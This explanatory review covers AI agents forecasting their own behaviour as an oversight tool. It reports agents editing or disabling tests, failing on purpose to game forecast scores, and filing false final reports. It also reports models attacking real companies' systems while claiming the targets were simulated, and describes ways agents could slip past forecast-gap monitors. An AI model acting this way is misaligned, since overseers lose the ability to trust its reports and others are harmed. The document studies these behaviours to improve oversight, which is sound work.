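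The extra requests for help were poorly targeted. A change of decision was useful if the model got help with a question it would otherwise have got wrong, or answered alone when it would have been right. In the median case, only 42% of the changes were useful, 2 points more than if the changes had been random. Without the inserted sentences, the models had asked for help slightly more often on the questions they couldn't answer. The researchers wrote those sentences, so this doesn't show that a model's own forecast would have the same effect. If it does, an agent that gives itself a 30% chance of success may ask for help more often, but not necessarily when it needs it.

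A model's earlier answers can also affect its answers to different questions. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) placed a "yes" or "no" in the model's previous turn and measured how much this shifted its answer to a second question. The size and direction of the shift depended on the pair of questions, so saying "I won't edit the tests" may not always make an agent less likely to edit them.

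Some evidence suggests that making a forecast has little or no effect on behaviour. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' accuracy on eight tasks with and without a request to state their confidence, and found no difference. But the tasks were short questions, which give a model fewer ways to act on its forecast than an hour-long repair would.

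An overseer can use forecasts without knowing whether making them changes an agent's behaviour, because a program can copy the agent's conversation, ask the copy for a forecast, and let the original work without seeing the question. Kaddour and colleagues did something similar by having a second agent make the forecasts. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its chance of success after every tool call, so the forecasts could have influenced its work.

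### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

Even if the working agent never sees the forecast, the overseer does, and may cancel the job, offer help or watch more closely. Researchers call a prediction "performative" when it influences the outcome it predicts.

Suppose that forecasting a probability p of success leads to success with probability f(p). A self-consistent forecast is one that is still correct after its own effects, so it solves

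p = f(p).

Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point. For example, suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, perhaps because the agent gives up sooner after a low forecast. An agent that forecasts 80% then has a 60% chance of success. If it corrects its forecast to 60%, its chance falls to 50%, and if it corrects the forecast again to 50%, its chance falls to 45%. The corrections converge on 40%, where the forecast equals the chance of success.

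A self-consistent forecast doesn't always exist. Suppose an agent would edit the tests in 30% of jobs, and the overseer locks the test folder whenever the agent forecasts more than 10%. Any forecast up to 10% is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high because the agent can no longer edit the tests. At least one self-consistent forecast would exist if the actual probability of editing the tests changed continuously with the forecast, but the lock makes it drop suddenly from 30% to zero. The overseer could avoid the problem by asking a conditional question, such as how likely the agent is to edit the tests if the folder stays unlocked.

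Some situations have several self-consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank, and readers who decide whether to withdraw their money after reading the forecast. The probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, so honesty alone doesn't determine whether the bank is likely to survive.

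### Why accuracy rewards don't produce self-consistent forecasts

The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956 and that most later work also makes it.

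Without the assumption, the guarantee fails. The expected Brier loss from forecasting p is

L(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = p² + f(p)(1 − 2p).

For f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p, this simplifies to 0.2 + 0.1p.

| Forecast | Chance of success after the forecast | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.28 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.30 |

Lower loss is better, so the agent scores best by forecasting certain failure. With that forecast, its actual chance of success is 20%. The self-consistent forecast of 40% would have been exactly right and would have doubled that chance.

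The forecaster gains because a small error in the forecast adds almost nothing to its loss, while even a small influence on the outcome can make the outcome noticeably easier to predict. At a self-consistent forecast, the slope of the loss L is f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′(p) measures how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The slope is zero only if the forecast has no effect at that point or is 50%. Otherwise the forecaster can lower its loss by moving away from the honest answer.

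Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent but a different forecast scores better. If f is a randomly chosen smooth function, under mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty. They also show that the error is limited when forecasts have little influence, but errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common in their simulations.

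The bank example gives a more alarming result. If the Brier score is applied to their formula, the best-scoring forecast is a 100% chance of a bank run, and publishing that forecast makes a run about 95% likely. A forecaster could choose it without wanting the bank to fail, because a near-certain run is easier to forecast than an uncertain escape.

Some scoring rules partly remedy this for yes-or-no outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules whose best forecasts are as close to self-consistent as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no outcomes.

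The training method also affects whether a model learns to make forecasts that change the outcome. If a developer repeatedly trains a model to match newly recorded outcomes, each round treats those outcomes as fixed, and if the process settles, it settles on a self-consistent forecast. In reinforcement learning, the model makes a forecast, the job runs, and the model receives a reward based on the result. This can reinforce forecasts because of their effect on the outcome, even if the model doesn't understand why they worked.

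### An agent that controls the outcome

An agent can do more than influence the outcome through its forecast, because it also does the work. Suppose it will succeed with probability q and honestly says so. Its expected Brier loss is

q(1 − q)² + (1 − q)q² = q(1 − q).

If an agent succeeds with probability q and forecasts q, its expected Brier loss is q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to zero at q = 0 and q = 1. An agent that always fails and forecasts failure therefore scores as well as one that always succeeds and forecasts success. If an agent has a 60% chance of succeeding at a hard job, its expected loss is 0.24. Raising that chance to 95% would cut the loss to about 0.05, but so would lowering it to 5% by failing deliberately, which is usually much easier.

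In practice, developers would also reward success, and that can be enough to remove the temptation. Let success earn 1 point and let the developer subtract w times the Brier loss. An honest agent that tries to succeed expects

q − wq(1 − q) = q(1 − w(1 − q)),

while one that deliberately fails and forecasts failure gets 0. Failing pays only if w(1 − q) is greater than 1. If w is 1 or less, that never happens. If w is 4, it pays to fail on every job with less than a 75% chance of success, which for many agents would be most of the hard ones. So the weight on forecasting must stay small compared with the reward for the work.

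The same calculation applies to misconduct. An agent that edits the tests in 3% of jobs, and forecasts a 3% chance each time, has an expected loss of about 0.03. It could reduce the loss to zero by never editing them and predicting that it won't, or by always editing them and predicting that it will. The forecasting reward doesn't favour either, so any pressure against editing the tests has to come from elsewhere in the training.

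Added predictability is good when the agent keeps a promise that the overseer wanted it to make. If an agent looks for another repair when its first one fails because it said it would leave the tests alone, the forecast has worked as a commitment. But if the agent later finds that a test contradicts the specification, it should change course and report the contradiction rather than stick to the forecast. An agent could also become more predictable by stopping early or by always choosing the same mediocre method.

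*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) suggests that commitment can make an agent's behaviour more uniform without improving its results, although the study tested an instruction to commit and not a forecast. A Llama model with a search tool answered 100 research questions ten times each, and on the third step it was told to commit to a strategy. Its number of steps varied 28% less between runs than when it was given an irrelevant instruction of the same length. The reduction wasn't statistically significant when compared with an agent given no added text. Accuracy was about 91% with the instruction to commit, 90% with the irrelevant instruction and 92% with neither.

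### Rewarding the forecast separately

A developer can try to improve an agent's forecasts without rewarding the agent for changing its behaviour to fit them. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model in one conversation how it handles a type of request, and give it such a request in another. A scoring program or a panel of language models then judges how well the description predicts the behaviour. The developer can use this score to train only the descriptions, only the behaviour, or a weighted mixture of both.

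The researchers tested the first option on imaginary coins. The model had learned to write out sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias. For half of them, it had seen only the sequences, and it could imitate these coins but couldn't state their biases. The researchers scored its stated biases with R², which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for always giving the average and negative for anything worse. After they trained the model to give descriptions that fitted its own sequences, R² rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the coins used in that training, and was 0.64 on ten coins they had held back.

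In a second experiment, the model wrote rules describing which requests it would refuse. Training the descriptions let another model predict refusals from those rules with 92% accuracy, up from 36%. Training the behaviour instead cut the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without substantially increasing refusals of harmless requests.

Training an agent to describe its behaviour accurately and training it to act as it describes both raise the agreement between its words and actions, so a rise in agreement doesn't by itself show whether the descriptions or the behaviour changed. An overseer who wanted an accurate description of the agent's bad habits would want the descriptions to change, while one who already liked the agent's stated rules would want the behaviour to change.

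Rewarding only the descriptions removes the direct incentive to change the behaviour, but the behaviour can still change by accident, because the same weights produce both. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained on first-person reactions became more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong, among other changes. A prompt reproduced the effects of the training in 14 of 16 cases, so the training may have worked much like a description of a character for the model to play.

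### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar measured such accidental changes when they tried to teach models about their own habits. They chose a form of yes-saying, which they measured as the rate at which a model endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes", minus the rate when it is "no". This habit differs a lot between models, so a general theory of AI assistants is little help in predicting it.

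They showed four models groups of example questions and asked each model how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes". They trained each model to answer with its own measured rate, then tested its forecasts on 40 categories of question that weren't in the training and measured its behaviour again. The first three columns of figures are correlations, and the last is the change in the gap, where 0.10 is ten percentage points.

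| Model | Untrained forecasts and behaviour at that time | Trained forecasts and new behaviour | Trained forecasts and old behaviour | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Training made all four models better at predicting the habit, but it also changed the habit, especially in Llama, where the change was large. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a retrained model's forecasts partly describe its behaviour before retraining. Their figures support this for Qwen, whose forecasts fit its old behaviour better than its new. Llama's forecasts fit its new behaviour better, although it was trained on a record of its old behaviour. The Llama result is more encouraging than their summary suggests, and it resembles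 the experiment in which GPT-4o's forecasts partly followed a change in its behaviour.

To make the forecasts match the current model, a developer could measure the retrained model's behaviour, train on the new record, and repeat until the behaviour stopped changing. This is again a search for a fixed point, but for a whole model instead of the number p. The researchers ran only one round, in which Gemma came close to a fixed point.

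The models' forecasts also improved on the test of demographic bias, one of the other evaluations, but part of that improvement did not come from self-knowledge. The correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behaviour rose by 0.41. Training also made Gemma more typical, raising the correlation between its behaviour and the average behaviour of other models by 0.12, so forecasts based on a general theory of AI assistants would also have improved. Subtracting that 0.12 leaves an estimated gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma. The same subtraction reduces Llama's gain from 0.22 to 0.09. No version of the training improved forecasts across the evaluations in general.

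The researchers also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 questions about the model's next reply to a single prompt. Llama's accuracy on new questions of that kind rose from 46% to 74%, and a Qwen model's rose from 34% to 70%. The models' forecasts of how often they would do something hardly improved, with the average correlation going from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

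Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this may be explained by what training can teach a model to report, namely what it already computes about its reply to one prompt. In their account, a rate over many situations isn't present in any single computation, so the model has to memorise it separately for each type of question. They didn't look inside the models to check this. One test they propose is to have a model write its answer to each question before turning it into a forecast. This would show whether models can simulate themselves but don't do so unprompted.

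### Training a model to predict its accuracy

Yax and colleagues trained a removable adapter to forecast the original model's accuracy and kept that model's weights fixed, so the training did not change the behaviour being forecast. The network could no longer answer questions with the adapter attached, but it behaved exactly as before once the adapter was removed. An overseer could likewise attach an adapter for the forecast and remove it before the work starts, though the model making the forecast would then not be quite the same as the agent doing the work.

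The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training target was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Before training, the average correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, it was 0.73 on topics held out of the training data.

The average hides the models' tendency to track the consistency of their answers, not their accuracy, on unfamiliar subjects. The formula for consistency is

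consistency = 1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one, whether or not it is right.

On medical topics held back from training, one Qwen model's forecasts correlated 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It never forecast an accuracy below 25%, the score expected from guessing, even for questions it reliably got wrong. On held-back arithmetic problems, forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). These problems closely resembled the training problems, whereas a medical topic such as ophthalmology had no close equivalent in the training. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to models trained on arithmetic, the forecasts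 also followed consistency.

Yax and colleagues compare the two signals to two ways of knowing oneself. A model tracks its consistency using information about its own state, which is available for any question, but it tracks its accuracy by learning its record on familiar topics, as an outside observer could. The consistency signal appeared early in training and carried over to new subjects, while the accuracy signal appeared later and did not carry over. A model that holds a false belief as firmly as a true one may have no internal sign of which one is false.

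This limits forecasts of whether an agent will succeed more than forecasts of what it will do. An agent that always makes the same wrong repair will be too confident that the repair works, but its consistency is what matters for predicting which repair it will make, right or wrong. The experiment tested only small models answering single questions without written reasoning, so it is unclear whether the same signal exists for a long job.

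### Learning what the grader wants to hear

A model trained on graded forecasts may learn to satisfy the grader. This is mostly harmless when the model forecasts whether a file will change, because the grader can check the answer against the log and the model has to be right to score well. The risk is greater for situations that nobody can set up as a test, because the grader then has to judge whether the forecast sounds plausible, and "I would never do that" may score higher than an honest estimate of 5%.

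*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) studies reward-seeking, the general tendency of a model to aim at whatever it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to identify from behaviour alone. If a model learns that its grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, the model may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like that style too.

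The researchers therefore used invented documents to train models to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed which side the models took. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

This evidence comes from one training run of one older model, and a run with safety training might have gone differently. But it gives a reason to doubt that forecasts that are accurate early in training will stay honest. Researchers could use the same method to test forecasts directly, by training one copy of an agent on documents saying that graders prefer reassuring forecasts while overseers want accurate ones, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse. If the first copy forecast less misconduct than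 the second but behaved no better, its beliefs about the grader would be influencing its forecasts.

Even without such training, a model's statements can change while the information behind them stays the same. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* added approving, critical or irrelevant remarks to the prompt before asking models how confident they were. All three raised the models' stated confidence, and approving remarks raised it most. All three also weakened the relation between stated confidence and the probabilities the models gave to their answers. Instructing the models to report those probabilities accurately made no significant difference.

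## When does a gap between forecast and outcome point to misbehaviour?

When an agent's forecast turns out to be wrong, an overseer has to decide whether to investigate. The decision depends on how often honest agents produce the same kind of gap and how often misbehaving agents do. Either kind of agent can produce a gap or avoid one, and the login bug provides examples of all four combinations.

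| | Forecast and outcome agree | Forecast and outcome differ |
|---|---|---|
| Honest agent | It says it will leave the tests alone, and it fixes the bug without touching them. | It says it will leave the tests alone, then finds that one checks for a login format the company has dropped. It corrects the test and reports the change. |
| Misbehaving agent | It says it will switch off any test it can't pass, and it does. | It says it will leave the tests alone, then switches one off to hide a failure. |

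An overseer who investigates only gaps between forecast and log will look at both runs in the right-hand column but miss the agent that forecast its own misconduct and then carried it out. That agent is easy to catch, but only if someone also reads the forecast itself.

Cheating can also narrow the gap between a success forecast and the recorded outcome. Suppose the agent gives itself an 80% chance of fixing the bug, fails, and switches off the failing test. The remaining tests pass and the grading program records a success, so the Brier loss is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the agent had honestly reported that it couldn't fix the bug, the loss would have been (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

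If the agents in Ozer and Nti's impossible coding tasks had forecast success and the overseer had trusted the tests, the Claude models, which reported the contradictory test, would have shown a gap in nearly every run. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which always cheated, would have shown none. An overseer can make such cheating produce a gap by grading with tests that the agent can't see or change. But honest failures after confident forecasts are common, and they would also produce gaps under this grading.

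### How many alarms would be real?

The coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues gives an idea of how often a confident forecast coincides with failure. Their three agents failed about 72% of their jobs on average, and 62% of the forecasts for failed jobs had put the chance of success at 70% or more. Multiplying the two suggests that about 45% of runs combined a confident forecast with a failure. This is approximate, because the 62% pools all three models and every way of asking for a forecast. The share of failed jobs with a confident forecast was 72% when a second agent reviewed the finished repair and 45% when that agent had to look for bugs first, which would put the share of all runs between 32% and 52%.

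The rest of this calculation uses assumed rates, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of runs and every such run shows a gap. Out of 10,000 runs, the overseer would flag all 100 that involve misbehaviour, along with 45% of the 9,900 honest runs, or 4,455. Only about 2% of the flags would be right, so the overseer would have to investigate about 45 runs to find one case of misbehaviour. This estimate is optimistic, because some of the cheating would pass the tests and leave no gap.

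Now suppose the agent forecasts a single action that the log records, such as "I will not edit the tests." Assume honest agents break this forecast in 0.5% of runs, perhaps because a test turns out to be wrong, and misbehaving agents break it in 80%. The overseer would flag about 50 honest runs and 80 misbehaving ones, so about 62% of the flags would be right.

In general, if m is the share of runs that involve misbehaviour, h the share of those that the overseer flags, and e the share of honest runs that the overseer flags by mistake, then

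share of flags that are right = mh / (mh + (1 − m)e).

| Runs with misbehaviour (m) | Misbehaving runs flagged (h) | Honest runs flagged (e) | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 45% | 2% |
| 1% | 80% | 0.5% | 62% |
| 1% | 40% | 0.5% | 45% |
| 1% | 80% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 0.5% | 14% |

For a given rate of misbehaviour, the share of flags that are right depends only on the ratio h/e. The ratio is about 2 for the success forecast and 160 for the forecast about the tests. If 1% of runs involve misbehaviour, the ratio must be at least 99 for half the flags to be right. Whether half is enough depends on how much work a review takes. If checking a flag takes two minutes and the misconduct could be serious, an alarm that is right 14% of the time may be well worth having.

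The log would show an edited test whether or not the agent had made a forecast, so the log would be enough if honest agents never edited tests. The forecast helps if they often have good reason to edit them. Suppose honest agents edit tests in 3% of their runs, usually because the job calls for it. An overseer who investigated every edit would look at 297 honest runs and 80 misbehaving ones, so 21% of the flags would be right. If the honest agents announce most of these edits beforehand, so that only 0.5% of their runs contain an unannounced one, then flagging only unannounced edits raises the figure to 62%. However, an agent can then get a bad edit past the overseer by announcing it with a plausible reason.

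### What makes a broken forecast informative

The ratio can be high only if honest agents rarely break the forecast, so the forecast should concern a specific action that the log records. A program can check whether a file has changed, but nobody can show that an agent has broken a promise to "repair the bug carefully".

Detailed plans are specific too, but honest agents often depart from them. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a large-scale evaluation of programming agents told to follow a plan, reports that they followed it to varying degrees. An agent that skips a step because the bug was somewhere else has done nothing wrong. Each extra item in a plan also adds a chance of a false alarm. If a plan has ten items and honest agents break each one in 0.5% of runs, independently of the others, they will break at least one in about 5% of runs. Even if 80% of misbehaving runs still break the plan,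 the share of correct flags falls from 62% to 14%.

The overseer also has to know how often an honest agent breaks its forecasts, and small rates take many runs to measure. If reviewers found no broken forecasts in a set of runs they had confirmed were honest, they would need about 600 such runs to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%, because 0.995^600 is about 0.05. That estimate would hold only for similar jobs. An agent working on old software full of outdated tests will more often have good reason to break its forecast than one working on a new project.

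A forecast is also less informative if the agent's behaviour varies by chance. An agent that edits the tests in 3% of identical runs could forecast a 3% chance instead of answering "no", but then a single edit is no longer a gap, and the overseer has to compare the forecasts with the number of edits over many jobs. Over 200 jobs, a 3% forecast implies about six edits, and chance would almost never produce 20. Twenty edits would show that the forecasts were too low, but not whether the agent had misled the overseer or didn't know how often it edits tests. An update to the model, or to the program that runs it, can also make an old track record irrelevant.

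Comparing an agent with other agents, and with its own past behaviour, can help identify some innocent explanations. If five other agents given the same job also say they will leave the tests alone and then edit the same test, the test is probably wrong. If only one agent does so, or an agent starts doing so after months of accurate forecasts, there is more reason to investigate. Other models are a natural baseline because Blandfort and Pawar found that what a model says about itself fits other models nearly as well. But an agent may be misbehaving even if its peers do the same thing. Five of the seven models in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks cheated.

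Finally, the agent shouldn't gain anything by giving a convenient forecast. Training can create an incentive to do so, but so can the way an overseer uses forecasts. If an overseer cancels every job in which the agent admits that it might edit the tests, an agent that aims to finish its jobs has a reason not to admit it. This is hard to avoid, since an overseer asks for forecasts in order to act on them.

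### Agents that leave no gap

A forecast that an agent will "make whatever changes the repair needs" is too vague to be wrong. Broad questions encourage such answers. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that a model asked a general question about itself tends to fall back on stock claims, such as that it is helpful and harmless. An overseer can instead ask about named actions and require a yes, a no or a probability. But an honest agent that doesn't know must then guess, which makes honest errors more common. A conditional answer, such as "only if a test contradicts the specification", is often more accurate, and the overseer can still check it.

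An agent can also avoid gaps by saying before every run that it might edit the tests. No single run can prove this answer wrong, but because it never varies, the overseer should treat it as if the agent had made no forecast.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from the gap. An agent that plans to fail and forecasts failure leaves no gap. If it forecasts success and then fails on purpose, the gap looks the same as one caused by ordinary overconfidence. Comparing the agent's results with its earlier ones, or with those of models of similar ability, is more useful. If an agent fixed 70% of one type of bug last month and fixes 30% now, the drop needs an explanation whatever the agent forecast.

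Forecast gaps are also a poor defence against an agent that misreports on purpose and knows what the overseer checks, since it can cheat in ways the forecast question didn't cover. The method is more likely to catch agents that don't know their own habits, or that change course under pressure. The overseer also can't rely on an agent's own account of the outcome. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found that when agents went beyond their permissions despite having seen the relevant facts, 5% to 71% of their final reports were false, depending on the model. The overseer therefore has to compare the forecast with a log that the agent can't edit.

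### Mismatches that researchers have measured

No published study seems to have measured how well misbehaviour can be detected from gaps between agents' forecasts and their behaviour. Such a study would collect forecasts before both honest and misbehaving runs and report how often agents departed from their forecasts in each kind of run. The most closely related experiments cover parts of this design.

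Bobadilla and colleagues' harness makes a model declare the type and purpose of each command. They tested it on 206 tasks from ImpossibleBench. In these tasks, as in Ozer and Nti's, no honest program can pass all the tests. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, completed 400 runs and cheated in 49, changing the tests in 16 and tailoring their code to a faulty test in 33.

Comparing the declared type of each command with its effects exposed only 3 of the 49 cheating runs. In those three, the agent edited the test file with a command that it had declared to be read-only or to undo an earlier change. Two people also read the reasons that the agents gave, and judged that the reasons disclosed the cheating in 44 runs, including those three. One agent wrote that it was replacing a formula with a table of the expected answers so that the tests would pass. In three of the five runs that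 neither method exposed, the agent edited a test and gave a reason that only described the problem, for example that the test was incorrect.

The low figure of 3 is partly due to the design. The agent has to give a type only when it uses a shell command. These agents mostly changed code with separate editing tools, for which the harness fills in the type automatically, so none of the 33 runs with tailored code could have produced a contradiction. Requiring a type before every edit might catch more. But most of these agents openly stated what they were doing (the lower left cell of the first table), so the overseer needed to read their declarations and had little to gain from looking for mismatches.

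We also can't tell how useful either signal would be in practice. Bobadilla and colleagues don't report how many of the 351 other runs contained a false declaration, and the two readers looked only at runs in which the agent had cheated, so we don't know how often they would have suspected an honest agent. A simple check for changes to the test file would have caught all 16 runs in which the agent changed the tests, without needing a declaration.

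A refusal is also an implicit forecast that the agent won't do something. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports how seven models responded when asked to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those six then went ahead with tool calls. In the run that the paper describes most fully, the model called the request unethical and illegal, read the database several times, and then tried to run code that would remove the record. The seventh model, Mistral-7B, didn't refuse but took no unsafe action.

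This pilot study ran each model once on this task, and the models were already old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scoring was also strict, counting any tool call after a refusal as a mismatch, even one that only read a file. Yu and colleagues then replayed the failed runs through a check that compares each proposed action with what the agent has said, and it flagged all of them in time. But the check reused the code that had scored the runs, and the harmless comparison task was a single request to average a company's profits, so the results are too limited to establish a reliable error rate.

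One proposed explanation for why an agent refuses an action and then takes it involves no hidden plan. The usual agent loop treats a refusal as ordinary text, so the program prompts the model for the next action anyway, and the model supplies one. If that is right, a gap between a refusal and an action points first to a fault in the program around the model, though the danger to a patient's record, for example, is just as great.

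A third line of work uses forecasts of an action's consequences to influence the agent before it acts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested such guardrails in November 2026 on office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. A model predicted whether a proposed action would break a safety rule, either immediately or later. In one version the agent could ask for this prediction but didn't have to follow it, and in another the guardrail blocked actions predicted to be unsafe. In the main tests, the same underlying model both acted and predicted.

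Blocking raised all four models' safety scores on the computer tasks by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but used about six times as much text. Results on the household tasks were mixed. When agents on the computer tasks could decide what to do with a prediction, they changed their next action about 90% of the time but corrected unsafe actions in at most 20% of cases.

Some of the predicting models predicted most actions correctly but missed many of the risky ones. Several also became much worse at detecting risks beyond the immediate action. An agent faces the same difficulty when it is asked at the start of a job whether it will edit the tests an hour later.

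Zhao and colleagues also tampered with the predictions to test whether the agents used them. When they replaced the explanations given to one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points and its task completion score fell by 10.5. When they reversed the predictions, so that safe actions appeared risky and risky ones safe, the safety score reached 90, but task completion fell to 14, and an agent that gets almost nothing done rarely breaks a rule. Tests of forecast gaps as an alarm should include a similar control, in which the overseer receives shuffled forecasts from other jobs. If the overseer finds just as much misbehaviour with the shuffled forecasts, the benefit comes from the extra reviewing rather than the forecasts.

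In some of the recorded runs, the agent treated a prediction of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking anything else. A human overseer could easily make the same mistake with "I won't edit the tests" and look less closely at the job.

### Forecasts that rest on a false belief

An agent can sincerely forecast that it will behave well in a situation and then fail to recognise that situation when it arises. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

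One of them, an unreleased research model, spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real and decided that it was a replica. It then attacked strangers' systems. Anthropic's researchers later returned to various points in the record and asked the model whether it would take its next step if it were certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, it indicated that it would not. In 210 of those, it continued with the task anyway, usually either arguing that the targets were simulated or reducing what it planned to do.

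The model broke its forecast almost every time if we go by the facts, but not if we go by what it said it believed, because then the condition in the question wasn't met. Further experiments suggest that the conditional forecast was fairly accurate. The researchers reran the model from the point at which it had originally recognised a real company's name and stopped. With no changes, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns. It backed off in every rerun when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and in none when the sentence called the environment a simulation.

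The overseer could still do very little with such a forecast, because it depended on a judgement that the agent got wrong. A better question would leave the agent's beliefs out, for example "Will you connect to any address that isn't on this list?" The log can answer that whether or not the agent thinks the address is real. (The instructions in these tests never specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.)

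A false belief may not be an innocent explanation. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that description and said it shouldn't have drawn such strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they said. The researchers had shown fresh copies of the research model, one piece at a time, the evidence the original saw while deciding whether the internet was real. The copies read 66% of it as a sign of a real system, compared with 31% for the original.

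The difference was much larger for Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fresh copies of the model read 79% of its evidence as real, compared with about 1% during the incident. Mythos 5 had also said it wouldn't take a certain step if the target were real, and put the chance that it was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite that 5%, it lowered the figure to 1–2%. Another experiment added clearer signs of a real system just before the model committed to the upload. The share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

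Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task, and it classed both as misalignment. So a gap caused by a false belief can still point to misbehaviour if the belief was convenient and the evidence against it was easy to see. Overseers can check this in practice by showing the same evidence to a fresh copy of the agent, which avoids relying on the agent's own account.

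The incidents also show that rewording a question can easily create or remove a gap. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it correctly described as real. When the researchers asked whether it was authorised, it said yes in 75% of answers. When they then asked who had given the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's systems, it always answered that its actions weren't permitted. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to one question, and in 27% when told that its operators wouldn't read the reply. An overseer should settle the wording before collecting any forecasts, because otherwise the answers may differ only because the wording did.

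When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since. Although this test used reminders rather than forecasts, a promise made at the start of a long job may lose its influence in the same way. An overseer could ask for the forecast again shortly before a risky step, but this would give the agent more chances to adjust its behaviour to match its answer.

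An agent's explanation for a gap can mislead investigators. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs, which reviews records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Reasoning can also help, since the same program would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model hadn't written about the harm it caused. Still, an overseer who finds a gap is better off studying the log before reading the agent's explanation.

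### Admissions after the fact

An overseer can also ask an agent what it did wrong after it acts, rather than asking for a forecast beforehand. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to answer that question truthfully. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had given its normal answer, a system message asked it for a "confession". The confession listed the instructions that the answer should have followed, assessed whether it had followed each one, and mentioned any doubts. A separate model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score did not affect the reward for the answer, so the model could admit to bad behaviour and still keep any reward it had gained from it.

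In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although the counts were wrong, and then admitted in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports that the probability of a model breaking instructions and then not confessing averaged 4.4%. This seems to be a share of all answers, not of violations. If so, a model that broke its instructions in 20% of answers would have failed to confess about 22% of the violations. OpenAI says that nearly all the missed confessions were due to confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

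The researchers also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. Its answers got worse as it learned to exploit the grader, but its confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak grader scored them. OpenAI thinks this happened because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a consistent false one. The company calls the work, which used little training and data, a proof of concept.

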